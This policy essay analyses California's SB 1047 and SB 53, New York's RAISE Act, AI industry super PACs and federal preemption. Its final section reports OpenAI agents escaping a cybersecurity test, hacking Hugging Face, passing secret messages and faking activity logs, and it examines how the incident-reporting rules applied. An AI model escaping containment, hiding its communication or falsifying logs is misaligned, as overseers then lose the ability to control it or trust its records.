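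But the explanations based on the bill's light requirements and on the earlier fight partly overlap. Wiener knew which requirements were burdensome because he had spent 2024 hearing about them. Even a light bill needs someone to write it, find sponsors and persuade the governor that he needs it, and Newsom had publicly committed himself to doing something about frontier AI when he explained his veto of SB 1047.

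### If SB 53 had come first

When Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, he could instead have introduced a bill with SB 53's main provisions: published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protections and CalCompute. He could not have written exactly the same text, because many of SB 53's findings come from a report published sixteen months later, and much of the evidence that committee staff cited on deceptive models dates from 2025.

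The legislature would almost certainly have passed such a bill, since it passed a far more demanding one. The companies would probably have fought it. OpenAI resisted SB 53 in 2025 even though it was clearly much milder than SB 1047, and in early 2024 there would have been no harsher bill to compare it with. Wiener would also have begun the year with a weaker claim that he was only writing the industry's promises into law, because companies did not make the Seoul commitments until May.

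Newsom's decision is harder to predict. In 2024 he signed AB 2013, which makes developers of generative AI publish information about their training data, so he had no general objection to transparency rules. He also wrote in the veto message that the state must adopt safety protocols. But SB 53 sets its main threshold by computation, as SB 1047 did, and he had complained that such a law overlooks smaller models. He would also have had no expert report to rely on, or to point to if the law went badly. On balance, a signature seems more likely than a veto, mainly because the bill would never have included the parts of SB 1047 that frightened companies most.

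The terms might have been worse, though. Wiener made concessions on SB 1047 throughout the summer of 2024, and in 2025 SB 53 lost its audits and nine-tenths of its maximum penalty in a single round of changes. A bill that started with SB 53's final terms would have had no audits or $10 million fines to give up, unless Wiener had added them first. He might instead have had to trade away the incident reports or the duty to follow a published framework, and ended up with something close to the modest SB 53 of early 2025.

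California would therefore most likely have passed a thinner transparency law about a year earlier, without the quarrels of 2024 or the expert group. So it probably didn't need the fight over SB 1047 to get a transparency law. The fight more plausibly made the eventual law somewhat stronger, by prompting a report that favoured disclosure and by leaving Wiener with a larger bill to cut down. It is unclear how much stronger, and the gain has to be weighed against a year's delay.

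### New York's RAISE Act

New York is a partial check on this reasoning, because legislators there passed a demanding bill without first losing a fight of their own. Alex Bores's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed both houses in 2025. It closely resembled SB 1047, which had inspired it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The bill would have banned the release of frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, gave them 72 hours to report an incident, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

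Unlike Newsom, New York Governor Kathy Hochul could sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature would then pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. She signed the RAISE Act on those terms in December 2025, and the changes brought it much closer to SB 53. The 72-hour deadline stayed, but the maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that.

The case supports part of the thought experiment. New York's legislature, like California's, passed a tough bill at the first attempt, and the governor insisted on a milder law. Bores got a law signed without first going through a veto and a year of expert study. But he could borrow from SB 1047, and by December Hochul could cut his bill back to the standard SB 53 had already set. If California had passed nothing, she might have accepted more of his original bill, or she might have been unwilling to let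 New York go first.

New York's procedure probably mattered as much as its politics. If California had allowed the same kind of deal in September 2024, Newsom could have signed SB 1047 on condition that the legislature remove the parts he disliked, and the result might have looked much like SB 53. California's rules instead required him to settle any changes before the bill reached his desk. His administration did that with SB 53, but Wiener complained in 2024 that it had not done so with SB 1047.

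## Whether the fight hardened industry opposition

Leicht predicted after the veto that the industry would come back better organised, and it did. By November 2026, AI executives and investors had put tens of millions of dollars into congressional elections, through super PACs that did not exist when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Blaming the bill for this takes an argument in three steps:

1. SB 1047 showed AI companies and investors that a state could bind them.
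2. They responded by building political organisations meant to last.
3. Those organisations made later AI laws harder to pass.

Any one of these could be false while the others are true. For example, a different bill might have taught investors to fear state legislation, or they might have built a super PAC that then failed to stop any bills.

### Whether SB 1047 taught the industry to fear state law

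Some opponents were worried about other states while the California legislature was still considering the bill. In June 2024 Anjney Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, warned on a podcast that SB 1047 would "set a precedent for other states" and have effects abroad. Pluribus News quoted the remark and reported that the clash had "activated the venture capital industry". In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment" and claimed that nearly every major AI developer and investor was concerned about it.

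Midha had good reason to expect imitators. The Carnegie Endowment thought the bill mattered nationally because California is both the home of the technology and a leader in policy, and New York's RAISE Act later borrowed from the bill.

The industry had reason to expect state regulation before SB 1047. California's 2018 privacy law already bound the large technology companies, and in May 2024 Colorado's governor signed a law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. SB 1047 was different because it singled out the companies that train the largest models and would have held them responsible for catastrophes. An executive could have concluded from the veto that governors would protect the industry, and that lobbying hard at the end of a session was enough. Venture capitalists probably learned the most from the bill, because they had less experience of state legislatures than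 Google or Meta.

### What AI share prices can tell us

Newsom announced his veto of SB 1047 on a Sunday, and AI shares barely moved when trading resumed. If investors had expected the bill to do serious damage, the veto should have pushed the shares up.

Someone who thinks the bill was a real threat can reply that investors already expected the veto. This is possible, but it could explain the lack of a visible rise only if the loss they feared was fairly small. Before the announcement, share prices should have reflected the loss a company would suffer if Newsom signed, multiplied by the chance that he would. If investors thought the law would take 5% off a company's value and put the chance of a signature at one in five, the veto would have lifted the shares by about 1%, which is easy to miss in the ordinary daily movements of a stock like Nvidia. At the same odds, if they thought the law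 would halve the company's value, the veto should have lifted the shares by about 11%, which would have been easy to see.

So investors could have thought the law would be devastating only if they were almost certain that Newsom would veto it. His remarks at the Dreamforce conference had made a veto look more likely, but he had not committed to one. Looking at earlier dates doesn't help much. For instance, Nvidia published its quarterly results on the day the Assembly passed the bill, and those results matter far more to its shareholders.

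The flat share prices are therefore decent evidence that SB 1047 would not have wrecked the industry. They are weaker evidence about who would organise against the next bill, because OpenAI, Anthropic and most of the start-ups backed by Andreessen Horowitz had no publicly traded shares. A venture capitalist with stakes in dozens of small companies may fear a law that Google's shareholders can ignore, and a single rich investor with that fear can fund a super PAC.

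### Leading the Future and Meta's committees

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with plans to support AI-friendly candidates of both parties through donations and digital advertising. Fortune reported that it would follow the approach of David Sacks, then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser. It began in California, Illinois, New York and Ohio. According to an article posted by Future Caucus, its founders planned nonprofits alongside the super PACs to develop policy and score legislators on their votes.

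Political strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run the network. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy, and Vlasto has also advised Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC. Citation Needed's tracker lists four committees and an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors. One committee supports Democrats and another supports Republicans, so the same donors can help friendly candidates in both parties.

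The super PAC raised its money quickly and from very few people. It had raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). In the first three months of 2026 it raised another $25 million, all from the two men and their firm. The network claimed that its groups had raised more than $140 million in total by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed counts $75.1 million in the political committees, and some of the difference may be pledges or money held by the nonprofit.

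Meta announced its own super PAC, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, one day after Leading the Future was announced. A month later it set up the American Technology Excellence Project for state elections in the rest of the country. This focus on state politics is consistent with Meta having learned from SB 1047 to take state legislatures seriously, but several legislatures were by then considering bills it disliked, which may also explain the focus.

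It is less clear whether these organisations will last. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in October 2026 that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million and called the subject "so much of a distraction". Internal messages obtained by Lovely (*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, 2026) show that employees had pressed him to stop. The network finished the elections with just over $20 million. That is still plenty for a state campaign, but the network depends on Andreessen and Horowitz staying interested.

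### What the founders said they were reacting to

Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* quotes Moffatt and Vlasto telling the Wall Street Journal that "a vast force" wanted to slow down AI and "erect a patchwork of regulation", and that Leading the Future would be the counterforce. In their launch statement they talked about economic growth, national security and global leadership, and they don't mention SB 1047 in either quotation.

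The "vast force" sounds like the AI safety movement, which few people in politics had heard of before 2024. Newstalk ZB reported that Andreessen has dismissed organised campaigning for AI safety as "doomer astroturf", meaning a fake grassroots movement. His firm had led the campaign against SB 1047, so he knew these opponents mainly as the people who had nearly beaten him in Sacramento. That makes a connection between the bill and the super PAC plausible, although the evidence for it is who the donors were rather than anything they said about their motives.

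The timing suggests other causes. Leading the Future launched eleven months after the veto but only eight weeks after the US Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws. Its organisers could also copy the recent success of Fairshake, which with its allies spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections and helped to defeat prominent Democrats such as Senator Sherrod Brown. Congress then became friendlier to cryptocurrency. Vlasto said in 2025 that Leading the Future could do the same for AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) also traced the strategy to Fairshake's success.

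Newstalk ZB's article adds that AI companies had not faced the regulatory trouble that had held back cryptocurrency firms. The industry therefore seems to have organised because it saw an opportunity, not because a bill had hurt it. But SB 1047 was about the closest that American frontier developers had come to real trouble, so the donors may have wanted, in part, to prevent similar bills.

OpenAI's subpoenas are weaker evidence than the super PACs, because a subpoena is a tactic in one lawsuit and doesn't create a lasting organisation. In 2025 the company sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, as part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. But Nathan Calvin said the subpoena to Encode also asked for communications about SB 53, which the dispute with Musk alone doesn't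 easily explain.

### Whether state laws became harder to pass

Three of the four states where Leading the Future began now have frontier AI laws. Newsom and Hochul both signed theirs after the network launched, so if it was meant to stop states from regulating frontier AI, it failed early.

The new super PAC Leading the Future may still have helped to weaken the laws. Wiener removed the audits from SB 53 ten days after its launch, but the group had hardly had time to do anything, and Newsom's administration was already negotiating over the text. The case is stronger in New York, where Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would oppose Bores while Hochul was still deciding how much of his RAISE Act to accept. Brendan Fischer of the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on money in politics, told Transformer that a small group of megadonors was pressing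 candidates and officeholders to "fall in line". Hochul then cut the bill back, but she already had SB 53 to copy and could have wanted the same changes without any threat.

The industry got its way in 2024 through ordinary lobbying, without an AI super PAC. The super PACs later added a new threat to individual legislators, but governors were already willing to protect AI companies from the toughest bills.

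Leading the Future no longer presents itself as an opponent of state laws. Vlasto told CNBC that the group was not against them and cited its support for the RAISE Act, a strange example given that it had spent millions against the act's author. Still, the example suggests that the industry could accept the law once it was amended, or at least did not want to attack it in public.

### Preemption

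Companies that lose in the states can ask Congress to override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the ban from the bill. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had opposed the ban, so Encode and its allies can claim only some of the credit.

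Republicans tried again in November, "shopping" new language around Congress, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. When that attempt also failed, President Trump issued an executive order in December. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and had other agencies look for federal money they could withhold from states whose laws he considered onerous. But a president cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge, and anything broader requires Congress to act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt at preemption since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

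By June 2026 at least some members of Congress were asking for less. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had opposed SB 1047, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years. It also proposed federal rules, whereas the 2025 ban had offered nothing in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Congress had not passed a preemption law by the end of the year. After the November elections, Smith thought in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the patchwork of state laws would survive but that a federal standard had become possible.

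Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, argues that SB 53 is valuable mainly because it builds the ability to regulate in states that could act quickly if Washington does not, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with her. If Congress barred those states from acting, most of that value would disappear, even if companies kept publishing their safety frameworks.

SB 1047 probably made preemption more attractive to developers such as OpenAI, which had already asked for federal rules instead. But the ban proposed in 2025 would also have blocked state laws on deepfakes, hiring and much else. Its supporters could point to hundreds of state bills unrelated to Wiener, so SB 1047, vetoed the year before, was a small part of their case. The fight may have had more effect on the details of federal legislation, because Obernolte, who is now writing the federal version, learned the arguments about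 frontier models in 2024, as Wiener did.

### Alex Bores's primary

Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First, a rival network with substantial backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to help him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal election records to put the total for both sides at $21.3 million, which implies about $13 million for Bores. He finished second, even though on either figure much more AI money was spent for him than against him.

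Bores's loss is hard to read as the punishment that Leading the Future had promised, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who cared about AI regulation could therefore support it without choosing Bores. Lasher also had the support of Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman he had once worked for, which counts for a lot in a primary with several serious candidates. Some voters may also have disliked seeing one candidate at the centre of a contest between two groups of AI companies, whichever side they preferred.

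Other legislators may have drawn the simpler lesson that a state politician who writes a frontier AI law can face $8 million of hostile advertising. No one knows how many decided against introducing a bill for that reason, because such decisions leave no record. But they would also have seen Public First bring in even more money for Bores. The prospect of help from its network made the threat less frightening for legislators important enough to attract it, but an unknown legislator in a small state could not count on that help.

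The race seems to have made the industry far more cautious. The two networks spent $50.7 million in all the primaries, more than two-fifths of it on Bores, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but it also got unwelcome attention, and Sledge suggests that the New York primary may have led the industry to keep a lower profile.

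### Scott Wiener's election to Congress

In November 2026 Wiener won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up, defeating the candidate she had endorsed. Pelosi's opposition to SB 1047 had surprised the bill's supporters. Astral Codex Ten attributed it to her many friends and donors who invested in technology.

Pelosi's endorsement of someone other than Wiener in 2026 is not good evidence that she still resented the bill. She may have been unhappy that he declared his candidacy about two weeks before she announced her retirement. His victory doesn't show that voters supported AI regulation either. He had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for almost ten years and was best known for his housing laws, so he would have started the race as a strong candidate even without his work on AI.

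The result shows that antagonising the technology industry did not end Wiener's career. Comparing his race with Bores's reveals little more, because the districts, opponents and outside money all differed. Wiener will now be able to vote on preemption.

### AI money in the general election

Leading the Future made its largest bet on a competitive general-election race in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

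Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' election spending, found that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $74.7 million spent on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. These figures mostly reflect cryptocurrency spending, which White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, had calculated the day before at $170.5 million of the $250 million total. The AI share was $79 million, including spending by Public First, whose Republican candidates also mostly lost.

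Democrats won control of Congress, and anger about data centres helped them, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). That anger was largely about electricity bills and jobs. Voters who oppose a nearby data centre may never have heard of frontier models, so advocates of laws like SB 1047 should be careful about counting them as supporters.

The campaign advertisements make the results even less useful as a measure of opinion on AI. A committee in Leading the Future's network praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found both among more than 300 online campaigns. Advertisements about Donald Trump gave voters little chance to reject the industry's position on state AI laws.

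The elections did damage the reputation that the super PACs rely on. Fairshake had won influence partly because members of Congress believed it could end their careers. In 2026 it won every race where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate despite $64 million of industry spending. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that these groups get much of their power from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, which is now much reduced. Leading the Future borrowed Fairshake's method, so its next threats will also be less credible.

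### The split in the industry

The industry was already divided in 2024, when Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support. By 2026 the two sides were funding opposing political groups. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First and complained that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing efforts to help people understand the stakes of AI, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. Anthropic had barred the network from using its money on elections, Sledge reported, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own.

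Public First tries to win over Republicans too. In July 2026 its nonprofit arm announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Since 2024, safety advocates had lost more ground with conservative politicians than with any other group of politicians.

The two networks disagree less than their advertising might suggest. CNBC found that both support some safeguards and want to protect children online, and that they differ most over whether a federal standard should replace state laws. So Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic are partly competing over who writes the national rules, rather than simply funding opposite sides on whether to regulate AI.

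This is only partly good news for advocates. They now have a wealthy company campaigning beside them, which they lacked when SB 1047 reached Newsom. But the law regulates Anthropic, Public First's largest known backer, so much of the money may not be available for anything stronger than the company will accept.

### If there had been no SB 1047

If Wiener had introduced no frontier AI bill in 2024, Fairshake would still have succeeded that November, and Andreessen Horowitz, one of its largest donors, would still have seen what its method could do. Andreessen and Horowitz had other reasons to become more political. In July 2024 they announced that they would support Trump, and complained about how the Biden administration treated cryptocurrency and AI start-ups. Colorado would still have passed its AI law. State legislators would still have introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2025, congressional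 Republicans would have wanted to override them, and the Senate would probably have refused.

An AI super PAC would probably have formed by the 2026 elections even without the bill. A template, a strategist and donors were already available, and the companies had far more at stake as AI became more valuable. But Andreessen Horowitz would not have spent the summer of 2024 learning to run a campaign about AI, so the super PAC might have launched later or with less money.

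Without SB 1047, Leading the Future would probably have had different targets. Bores drew on the bill for the RAISE Act, so he might otherwise have written something milder or nothing at all, and the group would have needed another Democrat to make an example of. It might have cared more about Colorado's rules on hiring and lending, and less about a safety movement that had never come close to imposing legal requirements on anyone. SB 1047 gave the industry's donors a particular enemy, which is the part of the hardening that can most fairly be blamed on the bill.

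But advocates could have avoided provoking that opposition only by not asking for a binding law. A milder bill in 2024 would have caused less alarm, though probably still a fight. If they had waited, the industry would have organised anyway, with a Fairshake strategist and $50 million on hand, and advocates would have faced it without ever having taken a bill through a legislature.

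## What the narrower law left out

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Critics of SB 1047 had called such risks science fiction two years earlier. The officials who receive incident reports under SB 53 said the law did not require OpenAI to report the hack.

### Why the hack was not reportable

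Those officials work at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The office later said that the law was not intended to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains most of this. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the full definition. The theft of a model's weights counts only if somebody dies or is injured, and loss of control is covered only as "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI lost control of its agents,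 but nobody has reported any injuries.

The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt. The state's answer is less obvious here, because the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing whether the agents could hack, not whether they were honest. OpenAI would have a better argument under the law's last condition, that the deception must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Trying to do well on a test is very different from killing 50 people. But agents that can attack a company and hide it from their developer are a fairly good reason to think such a disaster has become more likely.

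Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, seems to regard the question as open. In December her office wrote in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that it was unclear whether any incident of the past year had met the threshold.

The gap was partly deliberate. One of the changes Wiener made in September 2025 to satisfy opponents limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the committee's analysis. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Legislators had written a reporting rule for events worse than any that had yet happened, and the first serious incidents were not severe enough to require a report.

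SB 53 also did not cover several other incidents, according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems, and Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 more incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks, Focal News reported in *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

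### What the first year produced

Incident reports are only one part of SB 53, so the hack does not show that the whole law failed. The law's overall performance is hard to judge because the incident reports and the companies' summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised overview until January 2027. Even if a company had filed an excellent report in March 2026, the public would probably not have heard of it by December.

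Some advocates expected this problem. Two months after Newsom signed the law, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gave the state no systematic way to check whether companies kept their commitments. ARI thought enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

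Whistleblowers were a weak substitute for inspection because late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed who its protections covered, as Winshell (2025) described in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. OpenAI noticed irregular activity by its agents in May 2026. SB 53 would not have protected a contractor who wanted to tell the state about it, or an employee whose job did not involve managing such risks. SB 1047 would have protected both if they had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Nobody is known to have tried to report the activity to the state.

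The law looks better when judged by its purpose, which was to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others (2026), explains that governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions and tries to give the state enough information to check them. Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group, co-wrote the report. It calls the law "a critical first step" and says that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

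By that standard the first year was disappointing, because companies disclosed the most useful evidence of 2026 voluntarily. But SB 53 gave legislators an agency to question and a definition to amend, and both made the August hearing more productive than it might have been.

SB 53 could still apply to the hack in another way. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the developer must follow it. If OpenAI had promised monitoring that it didn't carry out, Attorney General Rob Bonta could seek a penalty. He has said he is monitoring compliance with SB 53. In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests adequately, so the state had some recourse even without SB 1047.

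### Testing Wiener's claim

Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". We can check this against the final text, which the California Legislature sent to Newsom in September 2024. In the table, we assume the bill took effect in January 2025 and OpenAI's models met both the compute and cost thresholds, which is very likely for leading models in 2026.

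| Duty in SB 1047 | Would it have applied? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety protocol | Yes | The protocol had to cover a model's whole life, including its development |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | The duty included models in training and any copies the developer controlled |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Yes, but perhaps too late | Audits began in January 2026, and the first might have come after the hack |
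| Report the incident within 72 hours | Probably | No harm was necessary, but the incident had to increase the risk of a critical harm |
| Pay a civil penalty | Doubtful | The state would have needed to prove a violation that caused damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat |
| Assess the model before use, and not use it if the risk was unreasonable | Probably not | Training and "reasonable evaluation" were exempt |
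| Check the identity of large computing customers | No | This duty concerned cloud providers' customers |

However, the protocol and shutdown duties started "before beginning to initially train" a model. If OpenAI built the agents on a model whose training had started in 2024, it might have argued that these duties never applied.

Wiener's claim depends mostly on the incident report. SB 1047's definition of an incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. OpenAI could have said that the agents were only pursuing the task it had given them, but would have struggled to deny that its controls had failed.

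Every incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. The hack was not a critical harm, since it caused no mass casualties and no known damage close to $500 million. But the bill's definition included damage on that scale by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Breaking into another company's computers is a crime, so the hack was a small example of that conduct. Wiener could argue that hundreds of agents loose on the internet made a larger attack more likely for as long as they were free. OpenAI could reply that the hack had revealed an existing danger without adding to it.

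No court interpreted "demonstrably", so we can't be sure who would have won. OpenAI would probably have reported the hack anyway, because a short report to the attorney general is much less trouble than a lawsuit over not filing one. The report would have gone to the state, not directly to the public. But the 72 hours would have started when OpenAI learned of the incident, so what the company knew in May and June would have had legal consequences.

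The audits might have mattered more. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated the hack with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Under SB 1047, a company could not have negotiated to keep an auditor from examining the main question, whether it had complied with the law. But an audit in February would have been too early to cover a hack in June, and one in December would have come after everyone else had investigated.

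The shutdown duty would probably have changed little by itself. OpenAI could presumably already switch off agents running on its own machines, but it had trouble recognising that it should. SB 1047 also required the protocol to describe in detail when the developer would order a shutdown. That might have forced a decision when the first signs appeared, but only if OpenAI had written a condition that fitted them.

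SB 1047's toughest rule, its ban on unreasonably risky use, also did not apply to a model that a developer was only training or evaluating, and the agents escaped during an evaluation. The state could have argued that a hacking test with a route to the internet was not a "reasonable" evaluation. Otherwise it would have had to rely on a general duty to take reasonable care that models did not pose unreasonable risks.

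Wiener is right that SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and probably right that OpenAI would have had to report it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI went a little further, telling Mission Local that with SB 1047 in force, California could have started to set up mandatory audits, and companies would have had to take extra measures against such losses of control. The bill did contain that obligation, but we can only guess whether it would have led OpenAI to build a safer test.

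### Two years, and a law designed for updates

The former OpenAI employee who thought SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years called this a very rough estimate. The dates in the bills give it some support. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to publish safety documents from January 2025, a year earlier than under SB 53. Outside audits would have begun in January 2026. If the legislature passes an audit requirement in 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028, two years later than under SB 1047. If it also passes a duty that year to report a loss of control that injures nobody, that duty would start three years later than it would have under SB 1047.

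Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, answered that critics were ignoring SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is only partly true. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change which models and developers the law covers. The committee's list of definitions for this review does not include "critical safety incident", the definition at issue in the summer of 2026. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature, so updating the reporting rule takes a new bill, as it would for almost any law. In a September executive order, Newsom himself asked his agencies whether to widen the definition of a critical safety incident.

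### If Newsom had signed SB 1047

If Newsom had signed SB 1047 in September 2024, opponents would probably have sued through trade associations, so that no AI company had to argue under its own name that it owed the public less than reasonable care.

They could have argued that the published protocols were compelled speech. That same month, a federal appeals court had sided with X against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate content. The argument would have been weaker against SB 1047, because describing a developer's technical precautions involves less opinion than reporting on hate speech. They could also have objected that California was regulating business in other states, but the Supreme Court had upheld the state's rules on pork from out-of-state farms in 2023. They might have had a better case that "unreasonable risk" and "mass casualties"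 were too vague. A judge who agreed could have suspended the ban on risky releases and left the protocols, reports and audits in force.

The larger threat would have come from Washington. President Trump took office less than three weeks after SB 1047 would have taken effect. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the federal government has since "actively opposed" state attempts to regulate frontier AI. In June 2025 the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and changed its mission. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to consider the institute's guidance, and they might have had less of it than Wiener had planned for.

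One weakness of the ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 was its breadth, which threatened rules on deepfakes and children's safety that many Republicans liked. With SB 1047 in force, AI companies would have had a specific and fairly burdensome law to complain about. Their allies could have written a ban that covered only frontier models, and some of the state officials who fought the broad version might not have opposed it. As an ordinary bill, the narrow ban would still have needed 60 votes in the Senate, so SB 1047 would probably have survived, but it would have been at greater risk than SB 53 has been. It would also have been a more tempting target for the task force that Trump ordered in December 2025 to challenge state laws.

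If most of SB 1047 had become law, the attorney general would have had eighteen months of safety protocols to consult by the time of the hack, and could have demanded unredacted copies. The first audits would probably have been uneven, since SB 1047 would have required auditors four years before the 2030 date legislators later chose for SB 53. New York would have had a stricter law to copy in 2025, so Governor Hochul might have accepted more of the original RAISE Act.

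Signing SB 1047 would also have had drawbacks. Newsom would have had no reason to appoint his expert group in the form he did, and the bill did not require a public report on each new model or regular summaries of internal risks, though legislators could have added these later. Allowing for lawsuits and federal pressure, two years looks like a sensible upper estimate of the delay the veto caused. Signing would have helped most with audits and incident reports, and much less with safety documents, which the leading companies were starting to publish anyway.

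### California's response in 2026

On September 9 Newsom signed two laws on independent auditing. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A state agency has until January 2028 to decide what an organisation must do to qualify under SB 813. The registry does not have to be fully running until January 2029, as de Boer noted in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Both laws address the shortage of credible auditors, which would also have been a problem for SB 1047, but neither creates demand for auditors by requiring developers to hire them.

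Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, was the first state law to require outside safety auditors, according to the California State Senate's copy of a September 4 press release. In the release, Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois law, joined Wiener and Bores in asking the leading companies to slow down together. They proposed a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, under which companies would negotiate how fast to develop more powerful models until safety research caught up, and outsiders would verify that they kept to the agreed pace. The legislators called the Hugging Face hack "a warning shot". They said the agreement would not replace legislation, but that companies could start on it immediately.

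SB 1047 did not limit how fast a company could develop AI, as long as it managed the risks. By the autumn, lawmakers in Sacramento were discussing much more than Wiener had proposed in 2024. In October they questioned AI executives at another hearing and called for a broad set of safeguards, as Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.

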